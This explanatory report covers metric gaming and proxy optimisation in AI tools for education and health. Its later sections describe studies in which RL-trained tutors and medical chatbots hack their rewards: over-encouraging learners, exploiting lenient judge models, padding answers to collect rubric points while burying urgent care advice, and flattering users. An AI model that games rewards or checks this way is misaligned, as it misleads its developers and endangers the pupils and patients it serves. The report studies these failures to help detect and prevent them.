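# Metric gaming and proxy optimisation in AI tools for education and health

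## How a measure comes apart from the learning or health it stands for

Metric gaming means deliberately improving a measure in ways that the person responsible knows will not improve what it stands for. Proxy optimisation is a broader term for any process, deliberate or not, that selects for better values of a stand-in measure. Both occur in artificial intelligence (AI) tools for education and health because developers train, adjust and sell these tools using figures such as test scores, minutes of use, user ratings and blood pressure readings. These figures often improve along with learning or health, but they can also improve when learning or health does not, and occasionally when it gets worse.

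### Basic terms

Two imaginary products will serve as examples. One is a chatbot that teaches fractions to eleven-year-olds and shows their school a "mastery meter". The meter gives the share of topics on which a pupil has answered five questions in a row correctly. The other is an app that coaches adults with high blood pressure on diet, exercise and medication, and logs the readings they take at home with an arm cuff.

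The outcome is the learning or health that a tool is meant to produce, whether or not anyone measures it. For the tutor, that is a pupil's ability to solve unfamiliar fraction problems months later. For the app, it is fewer strokes and heart attacks and a longer life. These take months or decades to show, so developers rely on a proxy, a measure that is quicker, cheaper or easier to record. The proxies here are the tutor's mastery meter and the app's average cuff reading.

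Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. The mastery meter has little construct validity if pupils can press the hint button until the answer appears, and the cuff reading loses some if users log only their good days. In medicine, this kind of proxy is called a surrogate endpoint, a marker such as blood pressure or tumour detection that is used in place of how patients feel, function or survive.

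Researchers prefer to test a tool's effect with a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the tool, so that they can credit later differences between the groups to it. They usually report the result as an effect size in standard deviations (SD), which is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores. If pupils with the tutor average 62 marks, pupils without it average 58, and the standard deviation is 20, the effect size is 0.2 SD. A trial removes many sources of error, but if a trial of the tutor uses the mastery meter as its final measure, even a perfect one measures the effect on that proxy and not necessarily on learning.

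### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to use monetary targets. Each tended to choose the measure of the money supply that had moved most steadily with national income, and tried to control inflation through it. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. An oil shock and a property crash would have disturbed them anyway, but the British economist Charles Goodhart, in an account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), recalls that the breakdowns seemed most extreme in the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. He meant it as a throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Most people now quote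 Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion from social programmes. He presented an early version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) in Hungary in 1974. The paper argues that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. It also argues that the indicator becomes more apt to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". This second claim goes further than Goodhart's, because it means that a bad target spoils the figure and can also spoil the teaching or medicine.

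Campbell called his evidence mostly anecdotal, but one of his cases is close to the subject of this report. In Texarkana, on the Texas-Arkansas border, outside contractors brought teaching machines and individualised lessons into schools and were paid according to each child's gain on an achievement test. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought achievement tests may well be valuable indicators when teachers aim at general competence, but that they lose that value when the score becomes the goal of teaching.

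### Where optimisation happens in an AI tool

In the Texarkana case, people applied the pressure themselves. In an AI product, the pressure can enter at three places, and software applies much of it.

A measure can first diverge from the learning or health it stands for during training. Developers adjust a model's internal settings so that it produces more of whatever scores highly, and the score is nearly always a proxy. This can lead to reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward through behaviour its designers did not want. For example, in *Pedagogical Safety in Educational Reinforcement Learning*, Olukola and Rahimi (2026) trained a simulated tutor on engagement, and it gave encouragement far too often.

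Once the model exists, the company adjusts the product around it. Staff write several versions of the instructions, the reminders or the hint button, show each version to a different group of users, and keep the one with the best figures. Each comparison looks minor, but a hundred of them in a year amount to a strong search for whatever improves the figures on the dashboard.

A figure can also improve without any change in the product when somebody decides what to report or sell. Suppose a tool has no effect on ten unrelated measures, and the company tests each at the usual threshold, which gives a false positive one time in twenty. The chance that at least one measure looks like a success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. A brochure that prints only that measure is misleading even though the number is accurate. A school that compares brochures and buys the product with the highest number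 adds another round of selection.

A product can drift a long way from learning without anyone being dishonest. An engineer who keeps the version with the highest mastery meter may sincerely believe that it teaches best, and the drift can build up through a series of such choices. It is gaming only when someone raises the measure knowing that the outcome will not improve. *Artificial superintelligence alignment in healthcare* describes a hypothetical case that could be either: a hospital system instructed to minimise deaths in intensive care learns to transfer out or turn away the sickest patients. If a manager ordered those transfers to improve the hospital's ranking, that would be gaming. If the software settled on them by itself and nobody noticed, that would be drift. The mortality figure would be the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. The two need different remedies,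 because penalties and inspections deter people who know what they are doing but do little about drift that everyone involved mistakes for progress.

### Four ways a proxy fails

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) treat Goodhart's remark as a label for several mechanisms by which optimisation breaks the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They divide these mechanisms into four kinds (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial) and note that the kinds often occur together.

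**Regressional failure** occurs because any imperfect proxy reflects something besides the goal, so selecting for the proxy also selects for that other factor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a company builds 100 variants of the fractions tutor and gives each a score P = T + G. T is the variant's true effect on learning and has a standard deviation of 1 across variants. G is everything else that affects the score, such as familiarity with the quiz's layout, and has a standard deviation of 2. T and G are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero.

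Variances add, so P has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.24. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning variant scores about 5.6. But T accounts for only one fifth of the variance in P, so on average it accounts for only one fifth of the winner's score, or about 1.1. If the company could have selected on T directly, the winner's true effect would have been about 2.5.

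| Variants tried | Winner's score on P | Winner's expected T | Expected T if selected on T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

Selection on the proxy did some good here. The winner is better than the average variant, and the company got about 45 per cent of the gain it could have had, a share equal to the correlation between P and T. The mistake is to treat the advertised score of 5.6 as the real effect. The gap between the two grows as the company searches harder. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest kind of failure to beat, because a statistician who knows how much of the score is irrelevant can discount it, here by dividing by five. But the statistician can know this only if someone has measured the outcome at least once.

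The reassuring part of the result also depends on the bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage depends on the tails of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. With long tails, pushing the measure up can work against the goal. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm.

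In health, the gap between a proxy and what it stands for is often systematic rather than random. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* recounts how software from the company Optum used the cost of care to represent need when directing extra care to the patients expected to need it most. The program gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick White patients, though there is no sign that anyone intended this. Selecting patients for high predicted cost meant selecting for need plus whatever else makes care expensive.

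**Extremal failure** occurs when a relationship that holds across the ordinary range of a measure does not hold far outside it. Suppose that pupils who spend forty minutes a week with the fractions tutor learn more than pupils who spend twenty. If a company tunes its reminders until children spend five hours a week, nobody has observed whether the pattern still holds, and the extra hours may come out of sleep or reading. With the blood pressure app, lowering a very high reading to normal protects the patient, but lowering it far below normal can make the same patient faint.

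Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons for this. The model of the relationship may have been too simple, like a straight line fitted to the early part of a curve. Or the relationship may change at some threshold, so that even a correct description of the ordinary range stops applying. Either way, the failure is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because data from normal use give no sign of it.

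**Causal failure** occurs when someone acts on the proxy, or on something connected with it, and the action does not affect the outcome. In Manheim and Garrabrant's school example, scores on two tests are correlated, and a teacher trains pupils in test-taking skills that help on both. Scores rise but become less informative, and further training of the same kind may help less and less. In the crudest form, someone sets the measure directly, as when a teacher changes the grades. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a version that applies to chatbots. If informative answers happen to be long, a model that learns to produce length will make its answers longer without making them better.

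Doctors had long associated high HDL cholesterol, the so-called good cholesterol, with a lower risk of heart disease. *Proceedings of the 3rd annual Acute Cardiac Unloading and REcovery (A-CURE) symposium* reports that in the ILLUMINATE trial, contrary to prevailing thought, higher HDL was associated with higher mortality. Raising patients' HDL with a treatment did not give them the lower risk seen in people whose HDL is naturally high.

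**Adversarial failure**, the remaining kind, requires a second party with its own goals. Sometimes that party knows which measure someone else will use to select, and acts so that the selection serves those goals. Sometimes the person in charge creates the problem by attaching a reward to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant call this second case a cobra effect, after a possibly apocryphal story in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

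In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography classes the answers to questions on the statewide tests to improve her own performance rating. In hospitals, one target has been the share of emergency patients who leave before a clinician sees them. A department could lower that share by having a doctor briefly greet every patient at the door, without shortening the wait for treatment. *When Metrics Replace Values* argues that making this share a target changes behaviour in ways that can conflict with the aims of medicine. Goodhart observed that authorities want to show that they have met their targets, and may not object when they notice manipulation.

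### When rewards divert effort

The Greenville case comes from a footnote in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), the standard economic treatment of the subject. The paper is mostly about how rewards affect ordinary effort, rather than cheating. A worker usually has several tasks, an employer can measure only some of them, and rewarding those changes how the worker divides time and attention.

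A simplified variant of their model, again an illustration with invented numbers, shows how a proxy can rise while the outcome falls. The company behind the pressure app can put effort t into real coaching and effort g into lowering the logged readings by other means, for instance by prompting users to measure again until a low number appears. The measured improvement is

P = 0.3t + 0.9g,

so the proxy responds three times as strongly to g as to t. The effect on health is t − 0.5g, because flattering readings lead some users to put off treatment they need. Effort costs the company (t² + g²)/2, and a buyer pays it k for each unit of P.

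The company chooses t and g to maximise k(0.3t + 0.9g) − (t² + g²)/2. The best choice sets the marginal payment for each kind of effort equal to its marginal cost, which gives t = 0.3k and g = 0.9k. Put these back into the two formulas:

- The proxy changes by 0.3 × 0.3k + 0.9 × 0.9k = 0.90k.
- The outcome changes by 0.3k − 0.5 × 0.9k = −0.15k.

Paying more for the proxy raises it further but also does more harm to the outcome. Real coaching does increase, from nothing to 0.3k, but the damage from g outweighs the benefit. Exchanging the two weights gives P = 0.9t + 0.3g. The proxy still rises by 0.90k, but the outcome now improves by 0.75k. A buyer who sees only the proxy cannot distinguish the good contract from the bad one. The contracts differ in how easily each kind of effort moves the measure, which the buyer has to investigate separately.

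The arithmetic doesn't depend on motive. A company that knows repeated measuring improves nothing is gaming the metric, but the same result follows if its staff simply work on whatever improves the number, without planning to game it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's main model has no harmful activity. In it, how hard extra effort is depends on the total, so giving more attention to one task makes it harder to attend to every other task. A teacher can teach basic skills, which a test measures, or curiosity and higher-order thinking, which it does not. Any bonus for basic skills then draws attention away from the rest. They prove that if the unmeasured task is essential, so that the job is worth nothing without it, the best contract of the kind they study is a fixed wage with no bonus, even for a worker who does not mind risk. The proof assumes that people do a certain amount of good work without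 being paid extra for it, which seems reasonable for most teachers and nurses but less obviously so for a software company.

In *I Don't Want a Learning Dashboard for My Child*, the computer scientist Rachel Thomas (2026) recalls that her younger brother's Texas middle school cancelled his art, music and gym classes to make room for multiple-choice worksheets. This is one family's recollection and does not measure what pupils lost, but it fits the substitution that the model predicts.

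The model also implies that rewarding test scores is more worthwhile when teaching the tested skill makes the untested one easier to teach, because the two then no longer compete. Whether a bonus for fractions scores helps or hurts therefore depends partly on the empirical question of whether building arithmetic fluency in the classroom frees a teacher to work on reasoning or takes up the time for it.

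### The medical test for a proxy

Medicine has studied when a proxy can replace an outcome for longer than education has, largely because trials that wait for deaths are slow and expensive. In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, Prentice (1989) proposed a deliberately strict definition, under which a marker counts as a surrogate only if testing whether treatments differ on the marker is also a valid test of whether they differ on the true endpoint.

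To make this usable, he turned it into conditions on the rate at which the true event, say death, occurs. Write λ for that rate at time t, S(t) for the history of the surrogate up to then, and x for the treatment. The central condition is

λ(t | S(t), x) = λ(t | S(t)).

Once the surrogate's history is known, knowing the treatment does not improve the prediction of death, because the treatment's entire effect on mortality shows up in the surrogate. The surrogate must also help predict the risk of death, a condition written as λ(t | S(t)) ≠ λ(t). Prentice also had to exclude the unusual case in which the treatment changes the surrogate but the resulting changes in risk cancel out exactly, leaving average risk the same.

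For the blood pressure app, the central condition requires that two users with identical histories of readings face the same risk of stroke, whether the app or a family doctor lowered their blood pressure. An app that lowers readings by teaching people to measure at calm moments would fail this condition. For the tutor, two pupils with identical mastery records would need to be equally good at fractions later, however they achieved those records.

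A surrogate is therefore valid only for a particular comparison of treatments. Prentice's example is that some summary of blood pressure might work for comparing blood pressure drugs, but would hardly work for comparing cholesterol drugs, which can protect the heart in another way. For blood pressure drugs, blood pressure is medicine's standard example of a successful surrogate. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) could already cite ample evidence that lowering it reduces heart attacks and strokes, so trials of new blood pressure drugs did not have to count those events.

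The standard example of a proxy failing is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). A heart attack often damages the heart's electrical system and causes extra beats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes how these beats can lead to ventricular fibrillation. Patients with many extra beats were known to do worse, and several drugs suppressed the beats, so it seemed that the drugs would save lives. CAST tested this by randomising patients in whom the drugs had already been shown to suppress the beats, so the drugs had succeeded on the proxy before the comparison began.

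NEJM Journal Watch reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs flecainide or encainide had died (8.3 per cent), against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports that 90 per cent of patients on the drugs were alive at one year, against 95 per cent of those on placebo. Most of the excess deaths were from arrhythmia, which the treatment was supposed to prevent. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* cites another case, a drug for severe sepsis that significantly improved recovery from shock at 72 hours but raised the death rate.

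### Why correlation is not enough

CAST is instructive because the extra beats did predict death. Statisticians call its result a surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a marker and a better marker goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) separates two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether patients with a better marker have better outcomes, which patient records can answer. The second is whether treatments that improve the marker more also improve the outcome more, which can only be answered with a set of randomised trials that measured both.

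Buyse and colleagues' breast cancer examples show that a marker can predict patients' outcomes without reliably predicting a treatment's effect on them. Some patients have drug treatment before surgery, and in some of these the tissue sample from surgery contains no remaining invasive cancer. These patients had less than half the rate of later recurrence or death of the others (a hazard ratio of 0.44). Yet across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on this marker explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in its effect on recurrence or death. Another marker is survival without a return of the disease after surgery for HER2-positive cancer. Across 8 trials with 21,480 patients, a treatment's effect on that marker explained 85 per cent of the variation in its effect on overall survival. This supports using it as a proxy, which they estimate could halve the time to a trial's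 analysis.

They give three reasons why a marker can predict well in individuals and still fail as a guide to treatments. The treatment may affect survival in ways the marker doesn't capture, such as through toxicity. A background factor may affect both the marker and survival, as when patients with milder disease do better on both. Or doctors may give stronger treatment to patients who score badly on the marker, which reduces the differences in final results. Each reason has a counterpart in the classroom. A tutor may raise quiz scores while discouraging pupils from working alone. Able pupils will score highest on both the mastery meter and the final exam whatever the tutor does. And a teacher who sees a low meter reading may help the pupil.

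A company that reports a strong correlation between its mastery meter and national exam results has therefore shown only that students who score higher on the meter tend to do better in the exam. To find out whether tutors that raise meter scores also raise exam results, someone would have to run many randomised trials of different tutors or versions, record both measures in each, and check whether those that raised the meter most also raised exam results most. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) points out that some risk remains even when the correlation across earlier trials is very strong, because if a treatment's effects are small, marker and outcome can move in opposite directions in a new trial.

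Such evidence can also go out of date. Buyse and colleagues report that across 10 trials in advanced colorectal cancer, a treatment's effect on the time before the disease progressed explained 98 per cent of the variation in its effect on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, it explained 46 per cent. One likely reason is that patients whose disease progressed now had more effective treatments available, so the same delay in progression no longer meant the same gain in survival.

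## Training tutors and health assistants on a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its settings so that high-reward actions become more frequent. Over thousands of rounds, it finds whatever earns reward most reliably. When the reward is a proxy, this can lead to reward hacking.

### A tutor that learned to encourage

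The simulated tutor that Olukola and Rahimi trained on engagement teaches a Python course of 27 concepts. At each turn it picks one of eight actions: encourage, explain simply, explain in detail, give a hint, give an example, test knowledge, set an exercise or set a challenge. Each action changes the simulated learner's engagement and mastery according to rules the researchers fixed in advance. Encouragement can raise engagement by 0.8, more than any other action, but adds nothing to mastery.

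The researchers compared four tutors. One earned reward for engagement alone and another for mastery alone. The third earned reward for a weighted mix of mastery (0.5), engagement (0.3) and whether the action suited the learner (0.2). The fourth had the same reward plus two constraints: it could teach a concept only after its prerequisites, and it had to keep the work demanding enough over every ten turns. Each tutor taught struggling, average and advanced learners in 30 sessions of 150 turns, for a total of 120 sessions and 18,000 turns.

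| Reward | Share of turns spent on encouragement | Mastery gain, average learner | Severity index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | 25.8% | 0.013 | 0.645 |
| Mixed | 32.6% | 0.012 | 0.317 |
| Mastery only | 1.9% | 0.018 | 0.105 |
| Mixed, with constraints | 12.2% | 0.017 | 0.102 |

The second row shows an odd result: giving mastery half the weight made the tutor encourage more often than rewarding engagement alone did. Olukola and Rahimi suggest that encouragement was a reliable way to earn reward. At a weight of 0.3, an engagement gain of 0.8 adds 0.24 to the reward, while the mastery gain from an explanation or an exercise is small and uncertain.

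Units probably matter as well, because giving mastery half the weight does not necessarily give it half the influence. Before applying the weights, the researchers multiplied changes in engagement by 3 and changes in mastery by 100, and a typical mastery gain was about 0.01. If the 0.8 is the unscaled figure, one encouragement added 0.3 × 3 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the reward, compared with 0.5 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5 for a typical mastery gain.

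The severity index in the last column multiplies two quantities. One is the tutor's total reward as a share of the highest total that any of the four tutors earned. The other measures how often the tutor broke three standards: mastery should rise by a minimum amount over ten turns, the work in those turns should be demanding enough, and accumulated engagement should not exceed accumulated mastery by more than 20 per cent (after the researchers put both on the same scale). If a, b and c are the shares of the time that the tutor broke each standard, then

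severity = (reward ÷ highest reward) × √((a² + b² + c²) ÷ 3).

A tutor therefore has a high index only if it earns a high reward while often breaking the standards. The constraints cut the index from 0.317 to 0.102. Part of this fall is automatic, because demanding work is both a standard and a constraint. Without that standard, the index recalculated from the published rates still falls, from about 0.32 to 0.12.

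It is less clear whether learners benefited. The constrained tutor's mastery gains did not differ significantly from those of the unconstrained mixed tutor for any type of learner. A tutor with no constraints did practically as well on the index when its reward was mastery alone. The constraint on demanding work did prevent one kind of breakdown, in which some tutors repeated a single action in 85 to 93 per cent of a session's turns. The repeated action varied from one run to the next.

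The researchers set the effect of encouragement on mastery at zero, so the simulation cannot show that encouragement is useless. They describe this as a worst case and note that timely encouragement may keep a struggling learner going. The simulation also cannot show how often real tutors behave this way. Given the values the researchers chose, a tutor trained on engagement was likely to favour an action that scores highly on engagement. The more useful finding is that a large weight on mastery did not solve the problem, although the study tried only one set of weights.

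### The same pattern in student records

In a companion paper, *MC-CPO*, Olukola and Rahimi (2026) looked for the pattern in records from Junyi Academy, a Taiwanese online learning platform. They report that 26.5 per cent of interactions show engagement without a gain in mastery, and conclude that the problem is not an artefact of simulation. The figure comes from 340,988 interactions, about 2 per cent of the 16.2 million in the dataset.

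The claim depends on what counts as a gain. The paper counts an interaction as "engagement without mastery" when a student answers correctly and the platform does not raise its rating of that student. But a correct answer may still be part of learning even if the rating does not change. Suppose a platform raises the rating after every fourth correct answer. If a student learns steadily and gets everything right, 75 per cent of their interactions would still be counted as engagement without mastery. For a student already at the top level, all of them would be.

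A second dataset, from a Chinese mathematics platform, gives a rate of only 3.1 per cent. The paper attributes the difference to the students, who answered correctly more often. A simpler explanation is that the researchers measured mastery differently for this platform, using a running average of correct answers, which a correct answer will nearly always raise. Neither dataset records the decisions of a tutor trained on engagement, so neither can show whether such a tutor would hack its reward. They do show that a correct answer does not always come with a higher mastery rating, which is a reason to be careful about rewarding correct answers.

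The paper proposes rewarding engagement but, during training, restricting the tutor to concepts whose prerequisites the learner has mastered and limiting how often it may break standards like those in the severity index. A small example shows why it could matter that the limits apply during training. A tutor chooses between an action that gives a reward of 1 but teaches nothing and one that gives 0.6 and teaches. Without limits, it learned to take the first action 99.9 per cent of the time. When the researchers blocked that action after training, the tutor received almost no reward, because it had never learned to use the second. A tutor trained under the limit received 0.6.

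In larger tests, the method raised mastery gains by 18.3 per cent on the Junyi data and 54 per cent on the Chinese data. All the learners in these tests were simulations built from the records. The 54 per cent figure needs particular caution. The ordinary tutors' results on the Chinese data match those from a purely synthetic course in every digit the paper prints for both, even though the two courses supposedly had different concepts and prerequisites.

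### Scoring a medical answer with a checklist

A program can check whether a pupil's sum is right, but it usually can't check advice to a patient in the same way. Developers therefore use a rubric reward, in which a second language model, the judge, scores each answer against a weighted list of criteria.

The best-known source of such criteria is HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 health conversations for which physicians wrote individual rubrics. OpenAI released it as a test, and other developers have since turned it into a training target. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, working at the health company Optum, condensed some of its criteria into 29 general ones and used them as a reward. They report that the resulting models were competitive with models trained on the physicians' individual rubrics, at a much lower cost. One of their tests used HealthBench conversations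 that the models had not seen, scored with the original rubrics. Since the reward and that test share a source, a higher score partly reflects learning what HealthBench gives credit for. Their other dataset, which came from China and had its own rubrics, provides a more independent check. (Whether a high HealthBench score means that patients are better off is a separate matter.)

In the usual formula, each criterion k has a weight wₖ, which is negative if the criterion describes something the answer should avoid. The judge sets gₖ to 1 if the criterion holds and to 0 if it does not. The reward is

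R = [Σ wₖgₖ over positive weights + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) over negative weights] ÷ Σ |wₖ|.

The result lies between 0 and 1. To illustrate with an invented rubric, suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever. A short answer asks the baby's age and tells the parent to get urgent care if the baby is under three months. A long answer covers thermometers, feeding, clothing and warning signs, and mentions that some fevers need medical attention.

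| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises urgent care if the baby is under three months | 8 | Yes | No |
| Asks the baby's age | 4 | Yes | No |
| Lists three warning signs | 4 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 4 | No | Yes |
| Recommends extra feeds or fluids | 3 | No | Yes |
| Recommends light clothing | 3 | No | Yes |
| Recommends aspirin | −4 | No | No |

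The short answer earns 12 points for its advice and 4 for avoiding aspirin, which can be dangerous for children, so its reward is 16/30, or 0.53. The long answer scores higher, at 18/30, or 0.60, even though it leaves out the most important advice. If a careless judge counted the remark that some fevers need medical attention as advice to get urgent care, the long answer's reward would rise to 26/30, or 0.87.

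In training, the model writes several answers to the same question and shifts towards those that score above the group's average. After enough rounds, its answers would resemble the long answer.

### Weak and strong judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same small model with two different judges to find out how much of a rising reward comes from careless judging. They compared both judges with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which they did not use in training. The panel's members came from three developers so that the results would not depend on the quirks of a single evaluator. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83 per cent of medical criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92 per cent but cost much more to run.

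Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, and checked how many of them the panel rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria.

In medicine, the rate under the weak judge rose from 39 per cent to 65 per cent. By the end, no panel member could find evidence in the model's answers for about two thirds of what it appeared to be learning. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15 and 21 per cent, with no upward trend. Two larger models trained with the weak judge showed a similar rise, so the problem does not seem limited to small models.

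Training with the weak judge helped at first. The panel's score for the model's medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 over the first 250 steps, then slipped to 0.36. On HealthBench, which the researchers used as an outside check, the model's score rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 after 200 steps, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper's text says a quarter, but its listed scores give 19 per cent). With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. The weak judge's reward kept rising to the end of training, so it did not show when to stop.

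Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning signal that needs no panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely the same model would be to write those answers without it. When this likelihood stopped improving, the panel's score had usually stopped improving too. A developer could use this signal to decide when to end training, but it would not show which criteria the judge was getting wrong.

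The judges made three kinds of mistake. In 36 per cent of them, a criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some. In 35 per cent, the judge credited something that the answer merely implied. In the other 29 per cent, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required point, as with the long answer's remark about fevers. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. A better judge of the same sort would probably make fewer mistakes but still make some of each kind.

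The panel can also be wrong. Its members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 for agreement with medical experts' verdicts on about 3,200 criteria, where 100 is perfect agreement. The strong judge scored 80.2 and the weak one 76.3. Since the strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel did, some of the 15 to 21 per cent may be the panel's mistakes.

### When the checklist rewards a worse answer

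Even a strong judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a poor answer. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the original model with the one trained under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of medical questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when it judged without them.

On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Answers nearly tripled in length. The researchers point to the rubrics, in which about 90 per cent of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 per cent depended on avoiding errors or unwanted material. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way it could go wrong.

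The size of the reversal depends partly on how the researchers instructed the judges. They told judges working without a rubric to count false claims and to rank a short accurate answer above a long list with several errors. This is reasonable for medical advice, but it favours the original model's shorter style. On HealthBench questions, whose rubrics give more weight to avoiding faults, the overall decline was 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the main set. No clinicians took part in the comparison.

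*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a larger reversal and offers a different explanation. The researchers scored a small model on HealthBench's rubrics for individual conversations and on a separate group of HealthBench criteria that reflect a consensus among physicians. Training on a rubric reward raised the first score from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut the second from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral in text. In another case, advice to call 911 came after more than 2,000 characters.

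The paper attributes the problem to the reward being a weighted sum, which lets a model make up for missing a vital point by collecting easy ones, as the long answer about the baby's fever does. The researchers tested this before any training by editing the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A developer could run the same test on a new reward before training a model with it.

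Their repair sorts the criteria into a few groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient, and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. An answer that asks the baby's age but omits the urgent advice would then earn nothing for either. Grouping the criteria without rewording them raised the physician-consensus score from 26.0 to 34.9. Rewriting each group and adding a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care, brought the score to 36.8. Asking the judge for one overall score on the whole checklist gave almost the same result, 36.7. Shortening the answers by 42 per cent barely helped.

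All these scores are far below the untrained model's 54.1. Changing how the points add up recovered between a third and two fifths of the loss, so some of the rest could still be due to missing important criteria, which is Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. A model can also still make up for failing one group by doing well in another. The highest score, 66.3 on the physicians' criteria, came from training the same model to imitate a set of sample answers, without any reward. This also improved its results on HealthBench's individual rubrics, but lowered its score on a medical licensing-style exam from 65.2 to 59.5. As in the other study, language models did the judging.

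### Errors that leave the score unchanged

A reward can only discourage mistakes that lower it. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often medical errors lower a reward. They took answers from a language model, inserted one error into each, and had a judge score both versions with the same rubric. The errors were of 13 types, including wrong doses, missed drug conflicts and invented studies. Twelve clinical reviewers examined a sample of 117 pairs and, in 80 per cent of their reviews, judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care.

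On HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks, answers altered to contain errors most often tied with the originals. The researchers reported the chance that the original answer outscores the altered one, counting a tie as half. A rubric that ignored the errors completely would score 0.5, and HealthBench scored 0.599. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors that rubrics caught least often, although the reviewers agreed that these mattered. In one of the paper's examples, a dose a hundred times too high made no practical difference to the score.

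These experiments tested scoring and did not train a model. But if an answer with a wrong dose earns the same reward as one with the right dose, training on that reward will not favour the right one. Rubrics worked best when a criterion mentioned the specific fact that the error altered. A rubric's author can anticipate that an answer should send a patient with chest pain to hospital, but cannot list every wrong number it might contain.

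Farrow and colleagues tried two repairs. The first added a criterion for each type of error. It caught 91 per cent of invented evidence and 62 per cent of treatment errors, but the judge had been given the error types to look for, and it often flagged genuine studies as invented. The second broke each answer into separate claims and searched for evidence on each. In 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored as ties, it caught roughly 78 per cent of the inserted errors, but it also flagged claims as unsupported in 55 per cent of the original answers. Nobody checked whether those were real errors or false alarms, so it is too early to say whether the method would make a good reward or just teach a model to avoid specific claims.

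### Training on what users like

Some judges reward features that have nothing to do with health. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave their judges this weakness in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A small model trained with an ordinary judge improved from 42.8 to 47.4 on HealthBench. With a bonus for self-praise added to the reward, it scored 36.1 after training. With a bonus for phrases of blessing, it scored 43.2, losing nearly all the benefit of training. Models discovered a bias sooner when the feature it rewarded tended to accompany good answers early in training.

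This last finding is relevant to rewards based on users' approval. Good doctors and teachers are often warm and reassuring, so a model that learns from users' ratings may learn to be warm and reassuring more readily than it learns to give sound advice. Researchers call the result sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear.

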